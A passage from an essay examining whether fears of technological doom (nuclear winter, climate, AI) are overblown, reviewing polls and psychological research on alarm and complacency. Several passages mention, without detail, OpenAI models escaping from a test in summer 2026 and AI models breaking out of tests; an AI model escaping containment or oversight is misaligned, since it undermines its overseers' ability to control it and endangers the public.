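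He is right to reject the most extreme claim about climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for governments, does not forecast human extinction or an uninhabitable planet. His description of the effects of several degrees of warming as "moderate problems" is less well supported. The IPCC's 2023 synthesis report estimated that the policies in place at the end of 2020 would lead to about 3.2°C of warming by 2100, and it rated many of the risks at that level as high or very high. Sea level has risen by about 20 centimetres since 1901, and the rise is speeding up. Some activists wrongly predicted that cities would be underwater by 2015, but the danger remains. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists had barely studied the worst possible outcomes, so it is too early to be confident that those outcomes will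 or won't happen.

### Nuclear winter

Landau-Taylor's most contestable case is nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Harvests would fail around the world, and the famine could kill billions. He says the models behind the theory "have not held up well to empirical verification", and cites the smoke from oil wells in Kuwait in 1991 and from Canadian wildfires in 2017.

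The Kuwaiti forecast failed, as Zimmer (1992) reported. On the day the first wells were set alight, the astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the scientists behind the theory, went on television and compared the likely effects to those of the volcano Tambora, whose 1815 eruption left Europe and North America without a summer. But most of the smoke rose only about two miles, and the Asian monsoon did not fail. The smoke was about half as dark as expected, so the sun heated it less and it did not rise as far. Its particles also mixed with water, which probably let rain remove them sooner.

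This counts against the assumptions Sagan's group used, but less against the theory as a whole. The fires produced under 1% of the smoke expected from a full-scale nuclear war. British and German teams with more detailed simulations had predicted severe cooling near the fires and no effect on the monsoon, which is roughly what happened.

The Canadian fires gave a more mixed result. Yu, Toon and colleagues compared satellite observations with a climate model in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*. The smoke lasted about 150 days in the stratosphere, 40% less than the roughly 250 days a standard model predicted, so Landau-Taylor is right that it cleared faster than predicted. But 98% of the smoke was organic material, which chemical reactions in sunlight destroy. Only 2% was black carbon, or soot, which those reactions do not destroy. Smoke from cities would contain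 much more soot. Most nuclear winter studies had also assumed that the organic part would vanish quickly, and it lasted longer than they assumed.

The same fires confirmed another part of the theory. Sunlight heated the soot, and the plume climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. Owen Toon, a co-author who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, said in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that scientists had predicted this rise decades earlier but had never seen it. He added that the cooling after a nuclear war might be somewhat shorter than the models suggest. In the models, smoke from burning cities rises to 50 kilometres or more, and no fire has yet tested that prediction.

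The most thorough recent review, which the US Congress commissioned, is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It gives no estimate of how much a nuclear war would cool the climate. According to the National Academies, scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how a modern city would burn. Many earlier studies assumed that the combatants would use tens of thousands of warheads, whereas the review's largest scenario has 2,000.

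Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, adds that researchers mostly agree that a large amount of soot at that height would cool the whole planet. They disagree about whether that much would get there, and their views largely divide by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe effects, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt them. Landau-Taylor mentions that activists invented the theory. If that is a reason to doubt the theory, the doubters' employment is also a reason to question their doubts, but the answer still depends on the physical evidence about soot.

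So he is right that experts have no agreed case that nuclear war would end civilization, but he is wrong to suggest that observation has refuted the idea. Scientists are still studying the effects of nuclear war. Ross dates a revival of the research to 2007, and a United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. In August 2026, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* estimated that ozone damage from a war between India and Pakistan could cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century.

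### Do people simply get bored?

Public anxiety about nuclear winter faded in about eight years, not twenty or thirty, and Landau-Taylor himself names the end of the Cold War as a main cause. It was sensible to worry less about nuclear war once the Soviet Union had collapsed and the superpowers were dismantling warheads. The other fears can be checked in the same way, with approximate dates.

| Fear | Became popular | What ended or interrupted it |
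|---|---|---|
| War from the air | After 1918 | The war itself, from 1939 |
| Fallout that covers the Earth | 1950s | The 1963 test ban, then a slow loss of interest |
| Famine from overpopulation | 1968 | Bigger harvests and a missed deadline |
| Nuclear winter | 1983 | The end of the Cold War |
| A planet too hot to live on | Late 1980s | Possibly nothing yet |
| Hostile AI | 2022–2023 | A lull in 2025 and early 2026, then new incidents |

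Famine fits Landau-Taylor's account best, because the predicted date came and went. Climate may turn out to fit as well. He has the impression that few people are still as emotionally invested in it as they were in 2021, though he cites no survey. In the other cases, events gave people a reason to change their minds or something more urgent to think about. Boredom probably played some part too, but its effect is hard to measure because the danger was shrinking at the same time.

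### The argument from failed predictions

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". He treats the danger as nonsense on that basis, a conclusion that Landau-Taylor avoids. Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he says did pose a real existential threat.

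Another of Lewis's shaky examples is a pundit who warned in 2019 of a fast-moving pandemic with tens of millions of deaths. Lewis mocks the warning because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years, but that figure counts only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was not far off.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objects to this way of arguing. In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, he discusses people who conclude that AI will be harmless because coffee once caused alarm and turned out to be harmless. He compares this to concluding that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish. Anyone could also list dangers that people worried about too little, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which killed many people. A list of false alarms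 would be useful only if false alarms were more common than neglected dangers, and nobody has counted them.

How someone found the examples also matters. If a person went looking for false alarms, finding one shows only that at least one exists, which everybody knew. Alexander admits that his own side also goes looking for examples that suit it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, but it isn't evidence about whether superintelligence is possible.

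Old warnings about technology were often partly right. The blogger algon33 points out in *the doomers were right* that machines did put textile workers out of work and that coffee houses did lead to revolutions. But algon33 also thinks these innovations were worth having, and warnings that were right about manageable losses do little to support a warning of extinction.

Landau-Taylor's list is better than the coffee argument because his cases are all predictions that technology would destroy civilization, but it still includes only predictions that became famous. He says that other fears, such as engineered pandemics, never caught on because activists pushed other causes and some dangers make better stories. If that is why predictions become famous, we can learn little about whether a prediction is true from its fame or from the failure of other famous predictions.

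Even a fair list of failed predictions of technological doom would be short. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened in *n* trials, for someone who knows nothing else about it. The rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. After five failed predictions of doom, the sixth would have a one in seven chance of coming true, or about 14%, so five failures alone don't justify near-certainty that the next prediction will fail. The rule is unsuitable for estimating the risk from AI, because we know much more about AI than it assumes.

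### Records that only survivors write

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record that it had been correct. Suppose humanity faced five dangers in a row, each with a 20% chance of killing everyone. It would have about a one in three chance of surviving all five, and the survivors would look back on five failed predictions, just as they would if there had been no danger at all.

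Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper, and argued that it makes people underestimate such risks. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. We were certain to survive if the dangers were imaginary, but had only a one-in-three chance if they were as large as in the example, so it seems reasonable to treat survival as evidence that they were smaller. The dispute is about whether an observation can count as evidence when nobody could have observed the alternative.

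Smaller disasters and near misses are evidence about extinction risk, even though nobody would survive to record an extinction. Most technologies that could kill everyone could also kill a great many people and leave survivors, so a high risk of extinction should usually come with smaller disasters and near misses. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is reassuring. It is less reassuring that in September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, though the officer on duty correctly guessed that it was wrong. A lack of witnesses can't excuse Ehrlich's failed prediction, because a famine on the scale he predicted would have left billions of people alive to confirm it.

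### When a warning works

A successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. In the 1970s and 1980s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. The layer is now recovering and, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment, should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that people who deny climate change now cite the ozone layer as a danger that never materialized. The same reader mentioned the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail in January 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year.

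The evidence is stronger for ozone than for Y2K. Researchers worked out the chemistry of ozone loss, measured the hole over Antarctica and watched the gases decline after the treaty. Programmers spent years fixing software before Y2K, but another reader of the blog had expected serious damage at the small businesses that did nothing, which he estimated were about half of them, and was surprised when little followed. Perhaps their suppliers had quietly fixed the programs for them. These are only recollections in a comment section, but they suggest the right test, which is to look at what happened where nobody acted.

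Without a test of whether a warning helped prevent a disaster, people can excuse any failed prediction by saying the warning worked. Someone could credit *The Population Bomb* with preventing the famines it predicted for the 1970s, even though wheat seed was already on its way to India before the book was published.

### The AI lull of 2025 and 2026

Fear of AI is a current example of this cycle. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy described a lull in that fear. It recalled that more than 30,000 people had once signed a letter demanding a pause in AI development, and that legislators had drafted bills to restrain the most powerful models. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* had already described recent setbacks for people who warn about AI, and a "general vibe shift" against them.

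This came far too early to fit Landau-Taylor's schedule. The public had been worried about AI for about three years, and his twenty or thirty years would end in the 2040s or early 2050s. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* attributes the change of mood largely to disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If that is right, people relaxed because the technology seemed to be slowing down. Talk of extinction also faded while unease about AI in general was growing. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported a poll from the same month as the Centre's article, in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year before, and 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities.

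The alarm returned after the incidents of summer 2026. That September, two months after the OpenAI models escaped from their test, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the response with those to earlier resignations. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in its first two days.

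Several polls that month found widespread fear:

- A Politico poll, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), found that 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk that it would.
- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worried that AI would harm people on its own initiative, but that very few wanted to stop its development altogether.

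None of these figures has a matching figure from the lull, so they can't show how much fear of extinction rose or fell. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a broader question. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a change that small could be chance in a poll of 1,277 people. Public opinion may have changed much less than public discussion did.

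Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the 100 million views of Coxon's post. Americans had turned against data centres over the previous months, largely because of electricity prices, and were ready to hear the worst about the companies building them. The post may also have set off what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the fact that Coxon drew a larger audience than Sharma is not evidence that either was right or wrong.

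So far, fear of AI looks more like the short panics Harper describes than the long wait Landau-Taylor describes. It rose after ChatGPT, eased after a disappointing model and rose again when models broke out of a test. Landau-Taylor, writing during the lull, said that the fear had only recently become mainstream and that nobody yet knew how far it would spread.

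## Psychological explanations of alarm and of complacency

A mood that spreads through a society doesn't affect everyone equally. Two people can read the same report about an AI model that escaped from a test, and one loses sleep while the other gives it little thought. Psychologists have described mechanisms that could make the first person too frightened, and about as many that could make the second too calm.

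### Vivid stories and bad news

The best-known explanation of excessive fear is the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reviews the research behind it. In one study, people thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many, and that homicide killed more people than diabetes. In a follow-up, such errors correlated strongly with the coverage of deaths in two newspapers (0.85 and 0.89).

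Yudkowsky complains that journalists mention *The Terminator* in discussions of AI as if it were a historical case. He blames this partly on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number or image to pull a person's estimate towards it. In the classic experiment, a wheel of fortune stopped at 15 or 65, and people then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guesses were 25 and 45 respectively. Yudkowsky infers that a film or novel should have a stronger effect than a wheel. That is plausible, but the experiments he cites used numbers, not films.

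Detail can also make a story more convincing when it should make it less convincing. Researchers asked business students travelling to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, the students offered $17.19 to cover the flight home but only $7.44 to cover the entire trip, including that flight. A month-by-month account of the end of the world could persuade readers in the same way, because each added event makes the story easier to picture even though it also makes it less probable.

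People also pay more attention to bad news than to good news, a tendency psychologists call negativity bias. *Negativity drives online news consumption*, a 2023 study of headline tests at the website Upworthy, found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. The effect is small for any one headline, but it can add up over the many headlines that editors choose.

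### The appeal of an ending

Some people may believe in an approaching apocalypse because the belief gives their lives meaning. Kaslon (2019) draws on this idea, which comes from the folklorist Daniel Wojcik, to form an experimentally testable hypothesis that a threat to people's sense of meaning should strengthen their belief in an imminent end, but only if they already had little sense of meaning. *Introduction—A Common Structure* proposes a related function for the story of climate collapse told by groups such as Extinction Rebellion. The story offers no hope of saving the world, and activists can use it to experience the end in their imagination.

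Both ideas could explain why someone finds a prophecy of doom attractive. They are less useful for explaining a high estimate of one particular risk, because people can find meaning in almost any serious cause. A doctor who works on malaria also finds purpose in her work, but people don't assume that this is why she thinks malaria is dangerous.

### Rewards for alarm

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng asks why people who know AI well warn of dangers that he considers unrealistic. Much of his answer concerns incentives. Companies that train large models can use fear to persuade governments to burden their competitors, including those that release models openly. Founders can impress investors by suggesting that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Alarm easily attracts publicity, and it lets a company or a legislator pose as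 the saviour. New rules also create customers for businesses that sell help with compliance.

Ng then describes a process that doesn't require anyone to be cynical. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives attention or praise, and makes a stronger one next time. After a few rounds, commitment and consistency bias makes the person feel obliged to stand by what they have already said.

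Ng says he has seen this happen but gives no names or figures. Yudkowsky's history only partly fits the account. In the 2008 paper he recalls that AI once gave him "not the least anxiety", and that he reversed his view after working through the problems in detail. He also calls his old forecast of a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025 "complete gibberish". Someone driven by a desire to stay consistent would have defended both positions. His warnings have since become more extreme, as Ng would predict, but AI has also become far more capable, which could explain the change just as well.

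People also have incentives to reassure others. AI companies benefit when customers and legislators think the technology is safe. Ng openly declares his support for the AI community and for open-source models. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, so he too has a public position to stay consistent with. He concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

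### Dangers too large to feel

The availability heuristic can also make people too calm, because nobody remembers an extinction. A 1962 study of flood plains found that people treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst that could happen. In some places, dams and levees stopped the small floods, so people took fewer precautions and the average yearly damage went up. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) mentions the argument that the same habit leads people to neglect major catastrophes and new types of risk.

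Optimism bias is the tendency to expect things to go better than they do. In one study, psychology students near the end of their final-year projects predicted when they would hand in their theses, and when they would do so if everything went as badly as possible. On average, they finished 22 days after the first date and seven days after the second. A government that counts on having safeguards ready before a dangerous technology arrives may be making a similarly optimistic prediction.

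A third mechanism is scope neglect, in which people's concern barely changes with the size of the problem. In one experiment, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The usual explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird and choose an amount based on how that image makes them feel. People respond somewhat more to scale when human lives are at stake, but still not in proportion. When researchers raised the stated death rate from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, the amount people would pay to remove the risk rose by a factor of four.

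The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues called people's diminishing sensitivity to additional deaths "psychophysical numbing", because the sense of loss seems to work like the sense of brightness or weight, in which each equal step in sensation requires a larger increase in the stimulus than the last. If distress followed the logarithm of the number of deaths, a rise from ten million to 100 million would add no more distress than a rise from ten to 100. The death of all eight billion people on Earth would feel only about ten times as bad as the death of ten.

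Slovic adapted his term from "psychic numbing", which the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used to describe survivors of Hiroshima. Lifton interviewed survivors in the 1960s, and many told him that they had soon stopped feeling anything about the dead and dying around them. He later applied the term to people who lived under the threat of nuclear weapons. Lifton saw numbing as a defence against overwhelming feelings, whereas Slovic sees it as a limit on how feelings respond to numbers. In Slovic's account, it affects even people who have nothing to defend themselves against, such as students answering questions about birds.

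People also judge danger by how others react. In a well-known experiment, smoke entered a room from under a door. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky suggests that when people ask, "If the risk is real, why isn't anyone doing anything about it?", part of the answer may be that they are all waiting for someone else to look worried.

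### Anders and the courage to be afraid

Well before most of these experiments, the German philosopher Günther Anders centred his work on the gap between what people can do and what they can feel. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), he wrote that people's fear was "by far too small", because imagination and emotion are limited while the power to destroy no longer is. A person can mourn one victim but not a million. Goethe's Faust suffered because his powers fell short of his boundless feelings, and Anders thought modern people had the opposite problem.

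Anders called this mismatch the "Promethean gap". Dawsey (2026) explains in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* that Anders found it between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and machines and the human body. The gap produced what he called blindness to apocalypse. People occasionally try to feel the danger, find that they can't, and go back to everyday life ashamed, irritated or even relieved.

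In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders added a social cause, the division of labour. In his view, it teaches people that every problem belongs to some specialist, so they leave the bomb to politicians and generals and feel excused from fearing it. He dismissed the idea that people were living in an "age of fear" as a cliché that made them lazy, and told his readers to "have the courage to be afraid".

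This is close to the opposite of Furedi's view that Western societies are too fearful. Both could be right, since people might worry too much about food additives and too little about hydrogen bombs. Anders was writing when public alarm about the hydrogen bomb was unusually high, but he thought it was still too small for the danger. That claim is very hard to test, because nobody knows how much fear the death of everyone should cause. He also wants fear to match the size of a catastrophe and says little about its probability, so by his rule people should fear a one-in-a-billion accident as much as a likely war that would kill the same number.

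The later experiments support his narrower claim that feelings fail to keep up with numbers, but they give less support to his remedy. He wanted people to stretch their moral imagination through repeated exercises, and admitted that human emotional capacity might have a fixed limit. Dawsey, who writes as a socialist, objects that if the trouble lies in the makeup of all human beings, it is hard to see what part profit and class conflict play in it.

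### Belief in progress as a comfort

Optimism about technology may also meet an emotional need. *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) builds on the finding that people who feel they have lost control of their own lives like to believe that something else is in control, which for religious people can be God. Rutjens and two colleagues proposed that belief in progress meets the same need for secular people, because it includes the belief that humanity will control more and more in future. They first published this work as *Yes we can* (2010).

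In the first experiment, Dutch students recalled a recent event that they either could or could not control, then read an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion. Students who had recalled an uncontrollable event rated the essay's author lower, at 4.42 compared with 5.63 on a nine-point scale. In the second experiment, thinking about an uncontrollable future lowered the ratings of the author who attacked progress from 5.01 to 4.06, but hardly changed the ratings of an author who attacked the Dutch railways. This ruled out a general dislike of critical essays as the explanation.

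The researchers then surveyed 25 student passengers on an aeroplane and 18 students on a university campus. The passengers felt less in control and believed more strongly in progress, scoring 4.13 on a seven-point scale of that belief, compared with 3.41 on campus. The samples in these studies were small and consisted largely of young women. The researchers also did not assign students to the plane at random, and people who are flying somewhere may have other reasons to feel hopeful.

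*Things will get better* (2009) treats faith in progress as a buffer against the fear of death. *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014) reports four experiments in which people who read that science was advancing rapidly behaved in less environmentally friendly ways.

If Rutjens is right, people who feel they have lost control of events should believe more strongly in progress, at least for a while. That is a problem for the view that a stagnant society comes to fear technology. The experiments can't settle the matter, because recalling a missed train for a few minutes is a poor model of living through fifty years of stagnation. But they do show that optimism can be explained psychologically just as pessimism can.

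### The same errors in both directions

Nearly every mechanism that could produce alarm has a counterpart that could produce complacency.

| Source of error | Towards alarm | Towards complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of recall | Films and headlines make disaster easy to picture | Nobody remembers an extinction |
| Detail | A step-by-step story of doom seems likelier than it is | So does a step-by-step account of how the authorities will cope |
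| Attention and hope | Bad news attracts more attention | People expect their plans to go well |
| Comfort | An apocalypse gives life a meaning | Progress promises that things will be under control |
| Reward | Publicity, investment, rules that burden rivals | Sales, investment, freedom from rules |
| Consistency | People who have warned keep warning | People who have scoffed keep scoffing |
| Other people | Repetition makes a threat seem more plausible | Everyone else looks calm |

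Some errors can make people overestimate or underestimate a risk, depending on how they frame the problem. People overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Seven independent events that are each 90% likely have only a 48% chance of all occurring. Seven that are each 10% likely have a 52% chance of producing at least one. A critic of AI doom can list the steps that must all occur before a machine kills everyone and conclude that people overrate the danger. Yudkowsky points out that humanity could die out in many ways and concludes that people underrate it. Choosing between these conclusions requires knowing how the dangers work.

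General feelings about a technology also affect both alarm and complacency. When researchers gave people information that made nuclear power seem more beneficial, those people also judged it less risky, although the information was not about risk. People may likewise underrate AI's dangers because they enjoy using it, or overrate them because they hate it.

Overconfidence is another shared problem. In a study of causes of death, people who put the odds that their answers were correct at 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, and those who put them at a million to one or more were right 90% of the time. Yudkowsky applies such findings to experts who, without good data, put the chance of a disaster at one in a million. They also apply to his own reported estimate of 99.5%, or odds of about 200 to 1.

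Yudkowsky warns that readers who learn a list of biases can use it to dismiss any argument they find unwelcome. In an experiment on gun control and affirmative action, students who knew more about politics were similarly better at finding flaws in arguments they disliked, which made them more prone to bias.

### Temperament and mood

People's experiences explain little of why some see the world as more dangerous than others do. *World Beliefs Moderate the Effects of Trauma and Severe Illness* reviews research on the belief that the world is dangerous. The belief is fairly stable over time and only weakly related to living in a high-crime area or to traumatic events in adulthood. Even Holocaust survivors saw the world as only moderately less benevolent than similar people did.

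General outlooks of this kind are linked to judgments about particular threats. *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* found this link for the perceived threat of a pandemic across six studies. But when the researchers tried to change people's general beliefs, the perceived threat stayed the same. Either a short experiment can't change such deep beliefs, or the beliefs don't cause people to see a greater threat.

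There is less evidence that passing moods matter. In Rutjens's second experiment, thinking about an uncontrollable future dampened people's good mood, but it still affected their defence of progress after he adjusted for mood. *Polarization of beliefs as a consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that people in Spain disagreed more strongly that the world was about to end after the pandemic broke out, and agreed more strongly when the restrictions eased. If anxiety simply turned into expectations of doom, their answers should have moved the other way.

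### Who expects the end, and what they want done

In 2026, Matthew Billet and three colleagues published the most detailed study of these expectations. *End of world beliefs are common* describes six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a preregistered study of 1,409 Americans. About a third of the Americans believed the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers deliberately recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so the share in the whole population may differ somewhat.

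People also mean different things by "the end of the world." In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet says that some mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization, the destruction of the planet, or a transformation that leads to utopia. Many of these people are therefore not predicting an existential catastrophe.

Billet and his colleagues measured five dimensions of belief about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the person has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, ranging from debt crises to nuclear war and unregulated AI. They rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it,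 such as spending a massive share of the national budget or imposing martial law (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who thought the end of the world was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. People who thought humans would cause the end, and people who felt some personal control over the outcome, were also more willing to support extreme action. Those who expected God to bring about the end were less willing to support preventive action.

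People who believed the end of the world would be good tended to tolerate more risk. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were the most likely to see the end as a step towards something better. People with this hopeful view were also more supportive of extreme action, which puzzled the researchers. Perhaps some of them liked drastic measures such as martial law for their own sake, without being especially keen to prevent a catastrophe.

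These patterns remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, so an anxious temperament doesn't fully explain them. But the study is a survey and can't show that beliefs about the end of the world cause people's responses to risk. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* adds that the researchers did not test this link in Canada, where some of the pilot studies took place. The result about divine control may not hold everywhere either. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a 2026 study of climate attitudes across countries, describes the evidence on end-times belief and climate as mixed.

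On average, people who thought the end was close wanted more done, which counts against the common assumption that such believers have stopped caring about the future. Those who thought the matter was in God's hands were the passive group. They come closest to fatalism, although many look forward to the outcome.

### Is the public fatalistic?

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of what people think about extinction itself, four in the United States and one in China. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among 185 Americans and 15% among 143 Chinese participants, but the difference was not statistically significant. A minority of Americans gave very high figures, which raised the American average to 20%.

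Answers depend heavily on how such questions are worded. When participants in an older study estimated how long humanity would last, only 3.1% said 100 years or less. That need not contradict a 5% estimate, since someone who thinks humanity will probably survive for thousands of years can still allow a small chance of disaster before 2100.

Most participants thought extinction would be bad, and 63% of the Americans in the first study agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". Support was weaker when another American sample had to rank eight social issues. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

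The researchers then asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved first place. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. A 30% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, and even a 1% chance amounts to 80 million. Scope neglect would predict such high thresholds, although people may also have other reasons for them, such as a stronger duty to those who are suffering now.

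Two experiments tested ways to change people's priorities. In one, half of a group of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, which made the larger scale of extinction easier to see. Their median threshold for making extinction the top priority was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. But when they had to divide limited resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare, the two halves had similar preferences. In the other experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply probabilities by consequences changed neither the threshold nor the priorities, but it lowered people's median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

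People's priorities do not seem to depend much on the probabilities they state. If that is right, correcting their biases about the size of the risk, whether they overestimate or underestimate it, may do little to change what they want from their government.

Respondents showed little fatalism. In the first study, 92.4% of the Americans said that humanity could act to reduce the risk of extinction, though the question only asked about reducing it "at least slightly". In a later study with a more demanding question, two-thirds leaned towards the view that society could meaningfully reduce the risk this century. The median American thought the world should spend 11% of its income on the problem, and guessed that it currently spends 2%.

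People were much less confident in themselves, rating governments 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0 on a seven-point scale of ability to reduce the risk. Someone who holds this view may do nothing and look like a fatalist to a campaigner, even though they think the problem can be solved and that somebody else should solve it.

Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may still think extinction is inevitable in the long run, or that nobody can identify which actions would work. They collected their data between July 2022 and March 2024, well before AI models began breaking out of tests. The September 2026 polls suggest that fear has become common, but people can think the risk is high without being fatalists.

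### When people treat a prediction as settled

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment that produced something like fatalism on a small scale. The experiment adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants saw two boxes. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. They could take both boxes or only Box B. An AI system had supposedly predicted their choice, and Box B held $3 only if the system had predicted that they would leave Box A.

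The contents of Box B were fixed before people chose, so taking both boxes always earned an extra dollar. Yet more than 40% of participants gave up the dollar. When a random device filled Box B instead, 26% gave it up in the first study and 15% in the second. Those who gave up the dollar acted as though their choice would affect, or at least reveal, what was already in the box.

The AI was fictional and made no predictions. Participants in the second study guessed that it was right about 62% of the time, which is too low to justify leaving the dollar and taking only Box B, as many of them did. At that accuracy, even someone who treats their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted would expect $1.86 from Box B alone and $2.14 from both boxes. On that reasoning, taking Box B alone is better only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

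The title claims more than the experiments measured, because the researchers recorded people's choices, not the range of futures they imagined. "Faith in AI" is also a loose description. People's feelings about AI did not predict their choices, and neither did their beliefs about free will. In another study, which used imaginary situations such as a job interview, human experts' predictions had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's. Participants made the choice equivalent to leaving the dollar 37% of the time after an expert's prediction, 27% after an AI's and 11% with no prediction.

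A forecast of catastrophe from a respected expert or an AI system might weaken people's sense that they can still act, but Naito and Shirado tested only predictions about a person's own choices, mostly with a few dollars at stake. Their last study does suggest that the habit of taking only Box B is hard to break. Participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. In one group, the AI always predicted that participants would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty, yet 31% of the group still took only Box B in the fifth round.

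## Whether explaining a belief shows it to be false

Suppose psychologists showed that most people who expect technology to destroy humanity are anxious, have watched many disaster films or need a cause to support. A critic might see this as a reason to dismiss the danger. Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, finds debunking arguments like this one in disputes about colour, mathematics, religion and time.

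Applied to existential risk, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People hold high risk estimates because of mood, culture or bias.
2. Mood, culture or bias would produce those estimates whether or not the danger were real.
3. The people who hold them have no good reasons that are independent of mood, culture or bias.
4. So their high risk estimates are unjustified.

The argument fails if any premise is missing. A village may teach its children to fear floods because the river rises every spring. The children's fear is cultural, but the village wouldn't have taught it if the river were harmless. A hydrologist may be anxious by temperament and likely to fear floods anywhere, but also have thirty years of river readings that support the fear.

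Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that the danger is unreal. Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that debunking a belief doesn't show that it is false or justify believing the opposite. Kahane mentions someone who flips a coin to decide what to believe. Suppose a walker does this with a mushroom, and the coin comes up "poisonous". Her belief is unjustified, but the mushroom may still be a death cap, and a friend who ate it because coins are unreliable would be making a worse mistake.

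### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

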